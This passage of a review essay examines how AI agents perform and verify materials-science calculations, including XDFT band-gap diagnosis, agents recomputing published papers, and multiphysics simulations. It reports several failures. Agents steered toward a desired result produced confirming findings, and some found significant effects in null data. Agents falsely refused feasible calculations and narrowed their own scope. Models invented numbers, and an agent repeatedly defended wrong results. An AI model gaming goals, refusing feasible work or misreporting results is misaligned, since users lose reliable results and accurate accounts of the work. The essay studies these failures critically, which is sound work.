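2. The Manipulator turns the card into a modified crystal structure or new input settings.
3. The Simulator runs the DFT calculation.
4. The Comparator applies a fixed numerical criterion to the computed gap.

If the gap fails the criterion, the result goes back to the Reasoner, which picks another card. If it passes, the search ends and the card's claim becomes the diagnosis. For palladium oxide, XDFT tried four calculations with a Hubbard U, but none opened a sufficient gap. It then switched to the rock-salt crystal structure, and a gap appeared.

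After each case, XDFT updates its memory, which holds statistics on which cards have succeeded and written rules drawn from solved cases, such as when to give up on one type of card and try another. If no card fits, XDFT can write a new one.

### Updating the probability of a cause

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after a test:

P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) / P(result)

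P(cause) is the probability of the cause before the test, and P(result | cause) is how likely the result would be if that cause were true. P(result) is the sum of P(result | cause) × P(cause) over all the candidate causes.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent's calculation gives no band gap for an oxide that should have one, and there are three possible causes. The agent repeats the calculation with antiferromagnetic order, and a gap opens.

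| True cause | Probability before | Chance that this calculation opens a gap | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing magnetic order | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Wrong crystal structure | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Defects | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.75, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The successful calculation raises the probability of magnetic order only from 0.50 to 0.60, because adding magnetic order would often open a gap in the calculation even if the real sample had a different problem. Success would be stronger evidence if it were less likely under a wrong diagnosis. If the chance in the last two rows were 0.10 instead of 0.60, the same result would raise the probability to 0.90.

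XDFT's statistics answer a different question. Li and colleagues describe each card's success rate by a beta distribution, with a constant κ of 5. In the standard form of such an update, κ is the number of past trials that the initial estimate is worth:

new estimate = (κ × initial estimate + successes) / (κ + trials)

Suppose a card starts at 0.20 and then succeeds in 9 of 12 trials (these numbers are also invented). Its new estimate is (1 + 9)/17, or about 0.59. This is a sound way to predict whether the card will open a gap in the next material, but it doesn't measure how likely the card is to identify the true cause, because XDFT gets no feedback on whether its earlier diagnoses were correct.

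### What "resolved" means

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026 as *A self-evolving agent for explainable diagnosis of DFT-experiment band-gap mismatch*. Li and colleagues started with 124 materials and excluded 26. Eighteen had failed a data check, for example because the reference listed the wrong crystal structure or a measured value was off by a factor of ten. About one in seven apparent mismatches was thus a problem with the record, so an agent should consider data errors before exotic physics.

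XDFT resolved 78% of the remaining 98 materials, while four comparison methods resolved 19%, 20%, 69% and 71%. Most of XDFT's success therefore does not depend on what it adds to the best comparison method. Its lead over that method is about seven materials, and with a sample this small, chance alone could shift a rate near 78% by about eight points in either direction.

A case counted as resolved if the calculation correctly predicted a semiconductor instead of a metal, even if the computed gap was inaccurate. The Comparator classed a gap as only a partial match if it was at most half or at least twice the measured one. For a material with a measured gap of 1 eV, a computed gap of 0.6 or 1.9 eV would therefore be a full match.

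The later version of the paper has cleaner data. Li and colleagues screened more than 100,000 records and found 613 candidates. They traced each one to its original publication and kept 112, of which XDFT resolved 105. It resolved 69 of 87 cases in a first pass and 12 more after learning from the others. It also resolved 24 of a separate group of 25. In the paper's plots, the threshold a gap has to cross is 0.026 electronvolts, which is roughly the thermal energy at room temperature and very small for a semiconductor.

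The reference value was therefore a real measurement, and the researchers set the tolerance in advance, safeguards that many agent studies lack. But the agent knew from the start what it had to find, and the researchers used the computed gap itself to judge whether a diagnosis was correct. The audit of the original publications confirmed that the mismatches were real, but not the causes that XDFT gave for them.

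This also affects the claim that XDFT learns. Among 15 held-out materials, the card that eventually resolved the case ranked in the top three for 1 material (7%) at the start and for 12 (80%) after 60 cases, which saves a lot of computing time. However, the card that "resolved" a case is the one that opened a gap, so XDFT may only have learned which corrections tend to open gaps.

### Corrections that fit for the wrong reason

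An agent that knows the target and may try many corrections can find one that works by accident. Suppose a wrong correction has a one in ten chance of opening a gap. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured it. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the later study, the 87 searches used 345 attempts, about four per material, and in the first pass one attempt in five resolved a case. It is not known how many of those successes were false.

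For nickel oxide, a search that stopped at the first sufficient gap would have reported the wrong explanation. Li and colleagues used the material as one of seven test questions outside the main benchmark. XDFT's top-ranked explanation combined a Hubbard U with ferromagnetic order, in which all the magnetic moments point the same way. That calculation gave a gap of 2.50 eV, while the accepted explanation, antiferromagnetic order with a Hubbard U, gave 2.64 eV. XDFT avoided the mistake because in this part of the study it ran both calculations and also compared the total magnetic moments, which differ sharply.

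XDFT did less well on cadmium oxide. Eleven corrections failed, including a hybrid functional of the same type as HSE06 that overestimated the measured gap of about 2.3 eV by 0.51 eV. XDFT then wrote a new card that applied a Hubbard U to the cadmium atoms, which gave 2.24 eV. An error of 0.51 eV is ordinary for HSE06, so the rejected calculation may have shown only the functional's usual inaccuracy. The close match is also doubtful, because the computed gap is indirect, meaning the electron has to change its momentum as well as its energy, whereas the measured gap is probably direct. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call the diagnosis conditional.

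Palladium oxide raises a similar doubt. It normally has a tetragonal crystal structure, so a band gap in the rock-salt structure explains the measurement only if the sample had the rock-salt structure.

### What agents do when they know the desired answer

The best evidence on this kind of search comes from statistics, where one data set often allows many reasonable analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions stated a belief about the answer in a short paragraph. The researchers then asked the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. For each question, 20 agents received each of two opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier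 results in view, and then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

On the immigration question, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. After the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that no real link remained, the groups still differed by 0.008. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as they saw more results. The choice of the final model widened the gap further.

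Reviewers mostly missed this. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts accepted 31 of the 40 they were shown. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. A chemist who reads only XDFT's final diagnosis is in a similar position.

Studies differ on how much a stated belief matters. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran two agents 20 times each on the same immigration question. A belief in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which covers almost 5,000 runs, also found that beliefs alone had a modest effect. The difference may be due to study design, since Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one result from 100.

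An explicit goal has a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for supporting results, one of them, Claude Code, went from supporting the hypothesis in 10% of its runs to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. In Bertran and colleagues' study, the share of supportive verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and those that encouraged agents to seek confirmation. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no effects. The agents reported a statistically significant finding 54% to 98% of the time.

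XDFT is closer to this second situation. Nobody gives it a belief about the cause, but its search has a goal and ends when a gap appears.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that more analysis cannot solve this problem. An agent writing software can run the program and discard versions that fail, but an agent reanalysing existing data gets no new experimental result to test its explanations against, so further attempts mostly produce more plausible explanations. They want agents to focus on trying to disprove claims and, eventually, on designing experiments that could do so.

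Their demonstration is weaker than the argument. Two agents received the same American health survey. One was told to find a link between vitamin D and fewer depressive symptoms, and the other was told to find no link. The first reported a change of −0.045 points on a depression scale for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second reported +0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results are compatible, even if their conclusions sound opposed. The prompts also prescribed different methods.

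### Testing the diagnosis with a second measurement

XDFT can reasonably be defended because its corrections are physical claims that a DFT calculation can fail to confirm, as happened four times for palladium oxide and eleven times for cadmium oxide. This leaves it less freedom than a statistician, who can usually find another variable to adjust for, since adding magnetic order does not turn every metal into a semiconductor. The diagnoses also follow a sensible pattern. Magnetic order and Hubbard U account for most of the resolved cases with transition metals and rare earths, where PBE is known to describe localised electrons poorly, while a different crystal structure is the most common diagnosis for the other elements. Li and colleagues present each diagnosis as supported only under the stated approximations and open to revision.

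This reply answers part of the objection. The calculation is a real test of whether a correction opens a gap, but it cannot show whether the sample in the laboratory has the feature in question. A measurement that played no part in the diagnosis could:

| Diagnosed cause | Measurement to withhold from the agent |
|---|---|
| Antiferromagnetic order | Neutron diffraction, which reveals the arrangement of magnetic moments |
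| Different crystal structure | X-ray diffraction of the sample whose gap was measured |
| Defects | Number of charge carriers, and how the gap varies between samples |
| Electron repulsion described by a Hubbard U | Energies of the electrons in the affected orbitals, from photoemission |

The agent would have to commit to its prediction before seeing the second value, and the rival causes would have to imply a different result. In the invented example above, magnetic order had reached a probability of 0.60 as the cause. Suppose neutron diffraction then finds antiferromagnetic order, a result with a probability of 0.90 if that cause is right and 0.10 if it is wrong. This measurement would be much stronger evidence than the gap calculation was, raising the probability to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93.

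Well-known materials such as nickel oxide are unsuitable for such a test because a language model may have learned the answer in training. In the later study, when five language models were asked for the electronic states of the 25 separate materials, they identified 22 to 25 of them as semiconductors, about as many as XDFT's 24. A convincing test would need obscure materials or, better, new measurements, which are expensive.

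Two easier checks need no laboratory. The first borrows an idea from Miao and colleagues, who judge a reported result by how extreme it is among all the reasonable analyses of the same data. XDFT could run every applicable card on a material, rather than stopping at the first success, and report how many open a gap. The diagnosis deserves some confidence if only one card does, but if fifteen do, opening a gap is weak evidence that any particular one is right.

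The second check is to give XDFT a false experimental result to explain. An agent, unlike a human analyst, can be reset and run again on altered data, as Gunsilius and colleagues do. Researchers could give XDFT materials that really are metals and claim that experiments had found them to be semiconductors. Li and colleagues report a control with metals for the simpler task of recognising a material's electronic state, but the search for causes needs one too. If XDFT "resolved" most of these invented mismatches, its 78% would be poor evidence that it finds true causes. If it almost always failed to resolve them, the objection would be much weaker.

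## Agents that recompute published results

DREAMS and XDFT worked on problems that researchers had set for them. Other agents start from a published paper and try to obtain its numbers again. The reference value in such a test is usually another calculation, not a measurement. Measurement error and the effect of laboratory conditions then drop out of the sum of errors given earlier, which leaves

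agent's value − published value = (agent's numerical error − paper's numerical error) + (agent's model error − paper's model error)

If an agent recomputes a published result with the paper's functional, both results have the same model error, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The comparison can also miss numerical errors, because papers often state their cutoff and k-point mesh and the agent can copy them. A match therefore shows that the agent can repeat the paper's calculation, but it is hardly evidence about the material. If the results don't match, the two calculations differ somewhere, but the agent can't tell from the mismatch alone which one is wrong.

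### What a match rate of 76% covers

*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) gives revised results for the 111 recomputed papers mentioned earlier, all of which used the DFT program Quantum ESPRESSO. Each paper went to a fresh copy of the same agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the command-line program Claude Code. The agent wrote a summary of the paper and a plan, and kept a log as it ran the calculations one after another. It had a flexible limit of two to four hours per paper.

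The agents matched 75.8% of 571 numerical claims to within 5% of the published value, and 83.2% to within 10%. The median deviation was 0.9%. Only 6 papers received the top grade, which required every attempted claim to match within a tolerance the agent had declared. About 94 more received the next grade down, for results that were qualitatively right but slightly off.

These figures leave out every claim that the agents declared outside their scope. Some limit is unavoidable, since nobody can recompute every figure of every paper in four hours, but it lets the agents choose which claims they are tested on. The reported rate is the share of attempted claims that they matched, about 433 of 571, or 76%. Suppose they had excluded another 300 claims (an invented figure) and would have missed them all. Their rate over all 871 claims would then be about 50%.

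Agents appear to avoid work they could do. In early runs, they often declared that Quantum ESPRESSO could not perform a calculation when it could. Huang then added two short text files about the program and a rule to consult them before giving up. On 15 test papers, the false refusals stopped, and agents attempted vibration calculations for five papers instead of three. Huang also reports that agents narrowed the task and hurried to finish even when the prompt allowed unlimited time and asked for every quantity. Agents lose no points for either habit under this scoring. The excluded claims are probably harder than average, so the match rate probably overstates how much of a typical paper such an agent can reproduce, though nobody knows by how much.

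*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026; this is a different Huang) describes AutoMat, a benchmark in which experts, rather than the agent, chose the claims to reproduce. They selected 85 claims from ten papers, using information from the papers' original authors, and wrote a procedure for reproducing each claim, which the agents did not see. A separate language model compared each attempt with the hidden procedure and graded it from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. On 40 attempts that experts also graded, the model's grade was within one point of theirs 80% of the time.

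The best of five set-ups succeeded on 53% of the claims in AutoMat. One of the five was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the combination used in the Princeton study, and it succeeded on at most 53%. The Princeton rate is higher, as one would expect if self-declared scope inflates a score, but the two rates are not directly comparable because AutoMat includes molecular dynamics and machine learning and its grading covers the method as well as the number. Agents did worst on AutoMat when they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text alone, much as the Princeton agents had to do.

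An agent may also finish its task without reproducing the published results. In *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 physics papers to reproduce, agents mostly identified the right method and wrote code that looked complete. But small mistakes in formulas or numerical routines gave wrong results, and the end-to-end success rate was zero.

### Criticism that nobody asked for

The prompt in the Princeton study asked the agents to reproduce papers, not to criticise them. They nevertheless raised what Huang calls substantive methodological concerns about 47 of the 111 papers, or 42%. There were 88 concerns in all, and Huang sorted them by when they arose:

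| Phase | When the concern arose | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A | While reading, before any calculation | 3 |
| B | While diagnosing a failed calculation | 22 |
| C | After comparing a successful calculation with the paper | 49 |
| D | After checking with another calculation that used, for example, a different functional or grid | 14 |

So 85 of the 88 concerns came up only after the agent had run a calculation. (The first version of the study, from April 2026, gave 86. Huang has since moved one concern from phase C to phase A.)

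Of the three concerns from reading, one was only a corrupted file and another was missing atomic coordinates, which the paper had left to a subscription source. The third was a real physical error in a paper that gave the adsorption energy of phosgene, a toxic gas, as 142 rydbergs, or about 1,900 electronvolts. For comparison, carbon monoxide binds to platinum with less than 2 electronvolts.

Huang concludes that "critique emerges from reproduction, not from reading". The counts don't support so general a claim, because the agents weren't told to look for faults while reading. In a benchmark by other researchers, which Huang cites, language models found about a fifth of known serious errors by reading alone. In Huang's in-depth study of a transistor paper, an agent told to list its concerns before using any tools listed 14. It had a finished reproduction to look at but had run nothing itself.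 A fair test would ask some agents to criticise a set of papers after only reading them, and others to criticise the same papers after recomputing their results.

The rate also depends on the set-up. It was 42% over all the papers, including those run while Huang was still adjusting the prompt, but 60% in the final batch of 50.

Huang classified the concerns after the runs by inspecting the agents' summaries, logs and tool calls, which can establish when a concern arose but not whether it is correct. Alongside the counts, Huang does not report how many of the 88 concerns proved justified. The 14 concerns in phase D have some additional support, but it comes from the same agent. Huang also ran 12 papers again on another computer and found overlapping kinds of criticism for 7 of them. In 2 of those 7, the overlap concerned only the convergence of the agent's own calculations. Even perfect overlap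 would not show that the criticisms are correct, since two copies of one model can make the same mistake.

Until someone checks the agents' concerns, the 42% measures only how often agents object to papers. *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026), a follow-up study, cites it as the base rate for the claim that unreliable or insufficient reference values are the common case in frontier research. That claim may be true, but supporting it requires a count of confirmed errors.

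### Tungsten disulfide, where the agent was closer to experiment

A measurement is available for one concern. In a single layer of tungsten disulfide, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion splits the highest filled band in two. The paper gave the splitting as 571 millielectronvolts (meV), but the agent calculated 429 meV, about 25% less.

A difference of this size could come from a mistake in the agent's set-up. As a control, the agent calculated the same splitting for molybdenum disulfide, a closely related material, and came within 2% of the paper's value. A general fault in the set-up would probably have made this result wrong too. The control can't rule out a fault that affects only tungsten, such as a poor pseudopotential, or show whether that fault was in the agent's calculation or the paper's.

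The measured splitting is 400 to 410 meV, which favours the agent's value (5% to 7% too high) over the paper's (39% to 43% too high). Huang added the measurement after the run, so the agent was not given it before choosing its settings. It may have known the value from training, since tungsten disulfide has been studied intensively. But its target was the paper's value of 571 meV, so adjusting the settings to get a match would have moved its result towards that number.

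This case also shows the problem with using the match rate to measure quality. Under the 5% criterion, the agent's result for tungsten disulfide is a failure, but reproducing the 571 meV would have counted as a success.

### A transistor paper in depth

Huang had agents examine one of the 111 papers much more closely. In that paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2016, Pizzi and colleagues argued that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony could meet the industry's performance targets with gates (the electrodes that switch the current) shorter than 10 nanometres.

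Recomputing this paper's results takes four programs, and the one that simulates the current was last updated in 2016. A human and an agent spent about a week getting it to work. The program assumed electrons without spin, but their input described electrons with spin, which caused factor-of-two errors in several places. None of the errors caused a crash, and several offset one another for the device shapes in the paper, so a comparison with the published results could have missed them. The errors showed up only with other shapes and grids. Offsetting errors can therefore make a reproduction match a paper, just as they can make a calculation match a measurement.

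A fresh agent used the repaired programs to audit the paper in 2 hours and 11 minutes, without access to the journal's published referee reports. It listed 14 concerns, picked four to pursue, and ran nine further checks of individual claims.

One of the four concerned the band gap. The paper had used the PBE functional, which makes gaps too small. The agent wrote down its expectation that a more accurate, larger gap would make the transistor switch more sharply, then repeated the whole chain of calculations with the HSE06 functional. The gap grew by 68.7%, but the switching got worse. The gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold rose by 11.5%, and the on-state current fell by 4.1%. The agent recorded in its log that it had been wrong. According to Huang, the expectation comes from transistors in which electrons tunnel through the gap. In this transistor, electrons pass over a barrier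 instead. Adjusting the gate offsets about half of the change in the gap, which leaves the band that carries the current at nearly the same energy.

This is good behaviour. It probably helped that the agent had committed to a prediction before it saw the result, which made the contradiction hard to miss.

The agent's main objection was that the paper had set the contact resistance to zero. This is the resistance where current passes from the metal wiring into the semiconductor. The agent estimated how large this resistance could be before the transistor missed its target. A new agent, given the first one's audit, repeated the estimate with a better model of the contacts and got limits of 31 ohm-micrometres for a 5-nanometre gate, 77 for 6 nanometres and 125 for 7. The audit had called the paper's 5-nanometre claim "falsified". The new agent instead graded the designs, rating 7 nanometres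 robust, 6 marginal and 5 failing.

These grades depend on the contact resistance that real devices can achieve. The revised study uses the best measured contact to a two-dimensional material, at 123 ohm-micrometres. By that standard the 5-nanometre design clearly fails, and the 6-nanometre design would need a contact 37% better than the record. "Robust" is an odd label for the 7-nanometre design, because its limit of 125 is barely above the record. The first version of the study compared the same limits with a range of about 50 to 800, which makes the "marginal" grade easier to understand. The record was measured on a different material, molybdenum disulfide, so it is only a rough guide to arsenic.

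The second agent repaired other parts of the audit too. It extended a test of antimony that had not quite reached the required "off" current, and it replaced a pencil-and-paper argument about vibrations with a DFT calculation. But it made an error when it extrapolated a frequency of −22 per centimetre from the calculated vibrations. The minus sign denotes an imaginary frequency, which is a sign that a structure is unstable. Huang has since traced this value to the way the agent processed and fitted its data, and has withdrawn it.

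### Can an invented number survive?

Early versions of DREAMS made up results. Recomputation seems to guard against this for numbers that a real program has to produce, but an agent's report also contains numbers that no program calculated. Huang describes running the calculations as structural protection against a model's mistaken beliefs, and the band-gap episode supports that description.

For example, the agent took its benchmark values from the language model's memory. It remembered the contact resistance as about 120, close to the 123 that Huang supplied, but none of its calculations tested the number. The frequency of −22 did come from a calculation and was still wrong. Huang also inspected 61 sessions for how agents handled figures, and found none in which an agent opened a figure it had made, noticed a problem and remade it.

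The protection also requires the agent to compare its result with something. In the follow-up study, Huang had an agent choose its own research question and then test its methods on published values. One was the orbital magnetisation of manganese telluride, the part of its magnetism that comes from the electrons' motion rather than their spin. The agent's first result was 0.43 units, and it declared high confidence because the result had the right symmetry. A fresh session told to find faults then came across the published value of 0.176. The agent's result was 2.44 times as large and had the opposite sign, so the session lowered the confidence to low.

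Huang then ran a version without the step in which the agent has to reproduce published values. This agent also found the value 0.176 and copied it into its notes. Its own result was 0.066, but it never compared the two numbers in four rounds of review.

### A published value that had not converged

The agent that did make the comparison then adjusted its settings until its result was within 10% of 0.176. The same settings with a denser k-point mesh gave a result 70% away from the published value. The agent therefore refused to certify that the calculation had converged, and the resulting manuscript disclosed this.

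After the run, Huang concluded that the published value had not converged either. It depends on which electron states the calculation includes. The agent had therefore tuned its settings to an unreliable number. Huang writes that matching a single published value gives "consistency with published literature, not truth". The agent had seen signs of the problem, but its instructions ranked an error in the paper last among the possible causes of a mismatch. That rule is sensible when the agent's own mistakes are far more common than errors in papers, but it makes a wrong reference value very hard to detect.

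### Silent failures in an audit of 57 papers

Numbers can go wrong even before the first calculation, when the agent reads the paper. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, studied this with qwen3:4b, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The model searched papers on atom-thin materials with a pentagonal pattern for the settings that someone would need to repeat the calculations. For every setting it had to quote a sentence from the paper, and ordinary program code checked that the sentence was really there. Sharma lists five silent failures:

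- The software running the model cut off the beginning of long texts without warning. This happened to 9 of 69 documents.
- When a paper gave no value, the model sometimes filled the field with a placeholder such as 0.0 or 1.0.
- When the model did not fit entirely on the graphics card, its output could collapse into an empty record, as if the paper had reported nothing. This happened to 21 documents at least once in three passes.
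- In 30 cases, the model marked a setting as reported but gave as evidence a statement that the authors had not reported it.
- The model inserted numbers from memory, such as the lattice constant of penta-graphene in papers about other compounds, or made up a smooth series of plausible values.

Sharma added a check that each number occurs in the paper, to catch values the model invented. The check removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test, which could otherwise have ended up in the input files of later calculations. But it can't catch a number that does occur in the paper if the model assigns it to the wrong material. In one case, the model recorded the lattice constant of a silicon sulfide as that of pure silicon, and only a manual inspection revealed the mistake.

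The model was much better at finding settings than at recognising that they were missing. In an expert's sample of 25 papers, 95.7% of the settings it marked as reported were in fact there. Of those it marked as missing, only 36.5% really were missing, and on a larger graphics card at most 47.0%. This matters because the audit's main result is about missing information. Only 19 of the 57 papers appeared to report every necessary setting. For whole papers, the model and the expert disagreed about 5 of 25, but in both directions and with a net difference of one. So the total may be roughly right although the verdict on any one paper is unreliable. (Sharma did not search supplementary files, where journals often put such details.)

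The system then recomputed lattice constants with the DFT program SIESTA. The reference values again came from other calculations. In eight comparisons from four papers, the mean deviation was 2.3%, and six of the eight were within 2%. The largest deviations, about 7%, were for a compound of carbon and silicon. Sharma says in two places that the calculations started from the published lattice constants, although another passage mentions atomic radii instead. If they did start from the published values, the agent had an advantage, because each run began at the value it was supposed to test. A proper relaxation would still move away from a wrong value, but it could stop at a nearby energy minimum and miss a lower one further away.

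Program code decided when a calculation had converged, and the agent chose only which setting to refine next. In all 24 decisions it chose to refine a grid. It never enlarged the basis set, the mathematical functions from which SIESTA builds the electrons' waves, so the calculations passed the convergence test with the basis set unchanged. Yet Sharma blames the basis set for the main remaining discrepancy, recomputed cells that are too large by 0.09 ångström on average.

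Sharma gives no pass or fail verdicts because setting a tolerance would have required at least six distinct reference structures, and only two were usable. The audit reports only the deviations, which is less satisfying than a verdict but much better than choosing a tolerance after seeing the results.

### The same molecules with more and less information

An agent's success also depends on how much of the published calculation it already knows. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) varied how much their agent knew. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, calculated the energy needed to raise a molecule's electrons to a higher state while its atoms stay in place. The reference values are 558 such energies for 84 molecules from QUESTDB, a database of computed excitation energies. The researchers selected reference calculations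 that used nearly the same method as the agent, so the benchmark tests verification.

Multireference methods describe the electrons as a mixture of several arrangements, which is necessary when no single arrangement dominates. The user has to choose an active space, the small set of electrons and orbitals that the program treats in full detail. This set must be large enough to give a good result but small enough for the calculation to be possible. The program can also converge smoothly to the wrong excited state, and no convergence test on the energy will reveal the error.

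The agent worked with three levels of information. At the lowest, it had the program's manual and a database of active spaces from the literature, with instructions to ignore anything it knew from QUESTDB. At the middle level, it also had a set of expert rules for recognising and repairing failed calculations. At the highest, it had everything it needed to repeat the published calculations, including their active spaces.

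| Information given to the agent | Energies scored (of 558) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and literature | 139 (24.9%) | 0.373 eV |
| The same plus expert rules | 246 (44.1%) | 0.339 eV |
| Full published recipe | 378 (67.7%) | 0.023 eV |

Without the recipe, the error was about 15 times as large. An error of 0.37 eV is roughly the energy difference between green and blue light, so the predicted colour of a dye could be wrong.

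The error covers only the energies for which Lee and Rondinelli could confirm that the agent had found the same excited state as the reference. Comparing different states would be meaningless, but this restriction means that the mean error at the lowest level describes only a quarter of the benchmark. A chemist using the agent on a new molecule has no reference for identifying the state, and so cannot exclude the failures in this way.

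The selection also affects the comparison between levels. The average error was 0.373 eV without the expert rules and 0.339 eV with them, but the two averages cover different energies. For the 109 energies scored both ways, the error was slightly larger with the rules, at 0.268 eV against 0.242 eV. The published averages imply a mean error of about 0.85 eV for the 30 energies scored only without the rules, and about 0.40 eV for the 137 scored only with them. The rules clearly helped the agent find more states, including 14 of 30 double excitations, in which two electrons move up at once, whereas it found none of these without the rules. There is little sign that the rules made the energies more accurate for states the agent could already find.

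The error of 0.023 eV with the full recipe shows that the agent can follow instructions well, but not that it can judge a result. It had access to the QUESTDB material, presumably including the target energies, and could make up to eight attempts at each calculation. Successful calculations took 3.48 attempts on average. The agent still overlooked some of its instructions. Its program and the one used for the reference values average over excited states with different weights. Although this was in the rules, the agent used the wrong weights for 56 energies. The mean error was 0.045 eV for these and 0.008 eV for the 22 where it corrected the weights.

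## Multiphysics models that an agent validated wrongly

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes an agent that defended a faulty simulation to a sceptical user through three versions of the model. Its arguments grew more detailed as the user pressed it. The agents that recomputed published papers never had to defend a result to such a user.

### Growing graphene in a simulated furnace

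Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. To make it, engineers pass methane and hydrogen over copper foil in a hot tube, where the methane breaks down and leaves carbon on the copper. The tube in this study is 60 centimetres long, with its middle section at 1,273 kelvin and the gas at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The heat, the gas flow, the spread of methane and the reaction on the foil affect one another, so a simulation must compute them together. This is called a multiphysics model.

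The researcher who built it had trained in electrical engineering and had never studied fluid mechanics or used MOOSE, the open-source simulation program. Two agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, wrote the input files. The researcher ran them and checked the output.

Chiang and He tried three ways of working. In the simplest, the researcher asked for the whole model in a single prompt, and none of the resulting simulations converged. In the other two, the researcher built the model in six stages, from the temperature alone to the full surface reaction, with a numerical criterion for each stage fixed in advance. In one of these two, the agent also received four rules from the literature.

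| Set-up | Prompts, all stages | Prompts, last stage | Major corrections by the researcher | Confident misvalidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no literature | 36 | 23 | 12 | yes |
| GPT, with literature | 9 | 2 | 4–5 | yes |
| Claude, no literature | 16 | 11 | 12 | no |
| Claude, with literature | 10 | 4 | 5–6 | yes |

Confident misvalidation, one of the paper's eight categories of failure, means defending a wrong result with coherent physical reasoning. Wrong equation forms, misuse of MOOSE's components and numerical instability also appeared in three of the four set-ups. Geometry errors, missing physics, wrong units or parameters, and faulty links between parts of the model appeared in two. These counts are rough, since the appendix describes a unit error in a set-up where the summary table lists none.

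The literature saved a lot of work, but it did not prevent confident misvalidation, which occurred in both set-ups that had it.

### Wrong values and wrong equations

Chiang and He distinguish two kinds of silent error. One, silent drift, is a wrong value that nobody checks again. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake went uncorrected for 13 prompts. The ratio of the two speeds almost exactly equals the ratio of the furnace temperature to room temperature, so GPT probably calculated the speed of hot gas instead of cold.

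The check at that stage used the ratio of the speed in the middle of the tube to the speed at the inlet, so it could not detect that both were too high. The required ratio of 2 is also doubtful, because it holds for a round pipe. The final model is flat and two-dimensional, and the textbook value for that case is 1.5.

A false summit is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but solves the wrong equations. Both agents made such an error in the transport of methane. Let Y be the methane's share of the gas by mass, ρ the gas density and u its velocity. If Y is the same everywhere and nothing reacts, the flow should leave it unchanged. The correct transport term ensures this, because a steady flow neither creates nor destroys gas:

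∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

The agents left out the density and used ∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u. Gas expands and speeds up as it enters the furnace, so ∇·u is not zero. As a result, the simulation showed methane disappearing near the foil as if it were reacting. One attempt to suppress the effect made the methane fall to 27% of its inlet value. Switching off the surface reaction exposes the error, because any methane that still disappears must be an artefact.

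### The factor that limits growth

The misvalidation that Chiang and He follow most closely came in the last stage, with Claude and the literature rules. Let θ be the coverage, the fraction of the copper that graphene already covers. Carbon from methane can settle only on bare copper, so the rate of deposition should be

J = k pⁿ (1 − θ)^α

where k depends on temperature, p is the pressure of the methane, and n and α are constants. Claude's first version amounted to

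J = k pⁿ

With α = 1, the two formulas give these rates, as a percentage of the rate on bare copper:

| Coverage θ | With the factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The two formulas agree at the start, so a short run would not show the difference between them. Near full coverage, the correct formula's rate falls to zero, while the other formula's rate continues as if the copper were bare.

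Hydrogen also etches carbon away, at a rate proportional to the coverage θ. In the corrected model, deposition on bare copper is about 19 times as fast as etching of a full layer. Coverage settles where the two rates balance, at 19(1 − θ) = θ, which gives θ = 0.95. Without the factor (1 − θ), they would balance at θ = 19, which means 19 full layers on a surface that can hold only one. Claude's first version lacked both this factor and etching, so nothing balanced deposition. Its coverage levelled off anyway, presumably because the program capped it.

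### Three versions, one explanation

In that first version, the foil filled up but the methane concentration did not detectably change. Claude explained this with the Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction rate to the rate at which gas arrives. If the number is far below one, fresh methane arrives much faster than the surface consumes it, so its concentration hardly changes.

The next version had other defects. The reaction did not affect the gas, the methane concentration was a fixed number instead of the local value, and units were mixed up. Claude gave the same explanation.

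In the third version, the formula for gas density was inverted. Coverage reached 0.985 after half a second, which Chiang and He estimate is about 200 times too fast. The missing factor cannot account for this, because without etching, omitting it shortens the time to that coverage only about fourfold. When the researcher pointed out the anomaly, Claude again cited the Damköhler number. Prompted a second time, it gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion.

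(The main text blames the density error for the fast growth, but the appendix has it nearly stopping the reaction. How much each defect contributed is therefore uncertain.)

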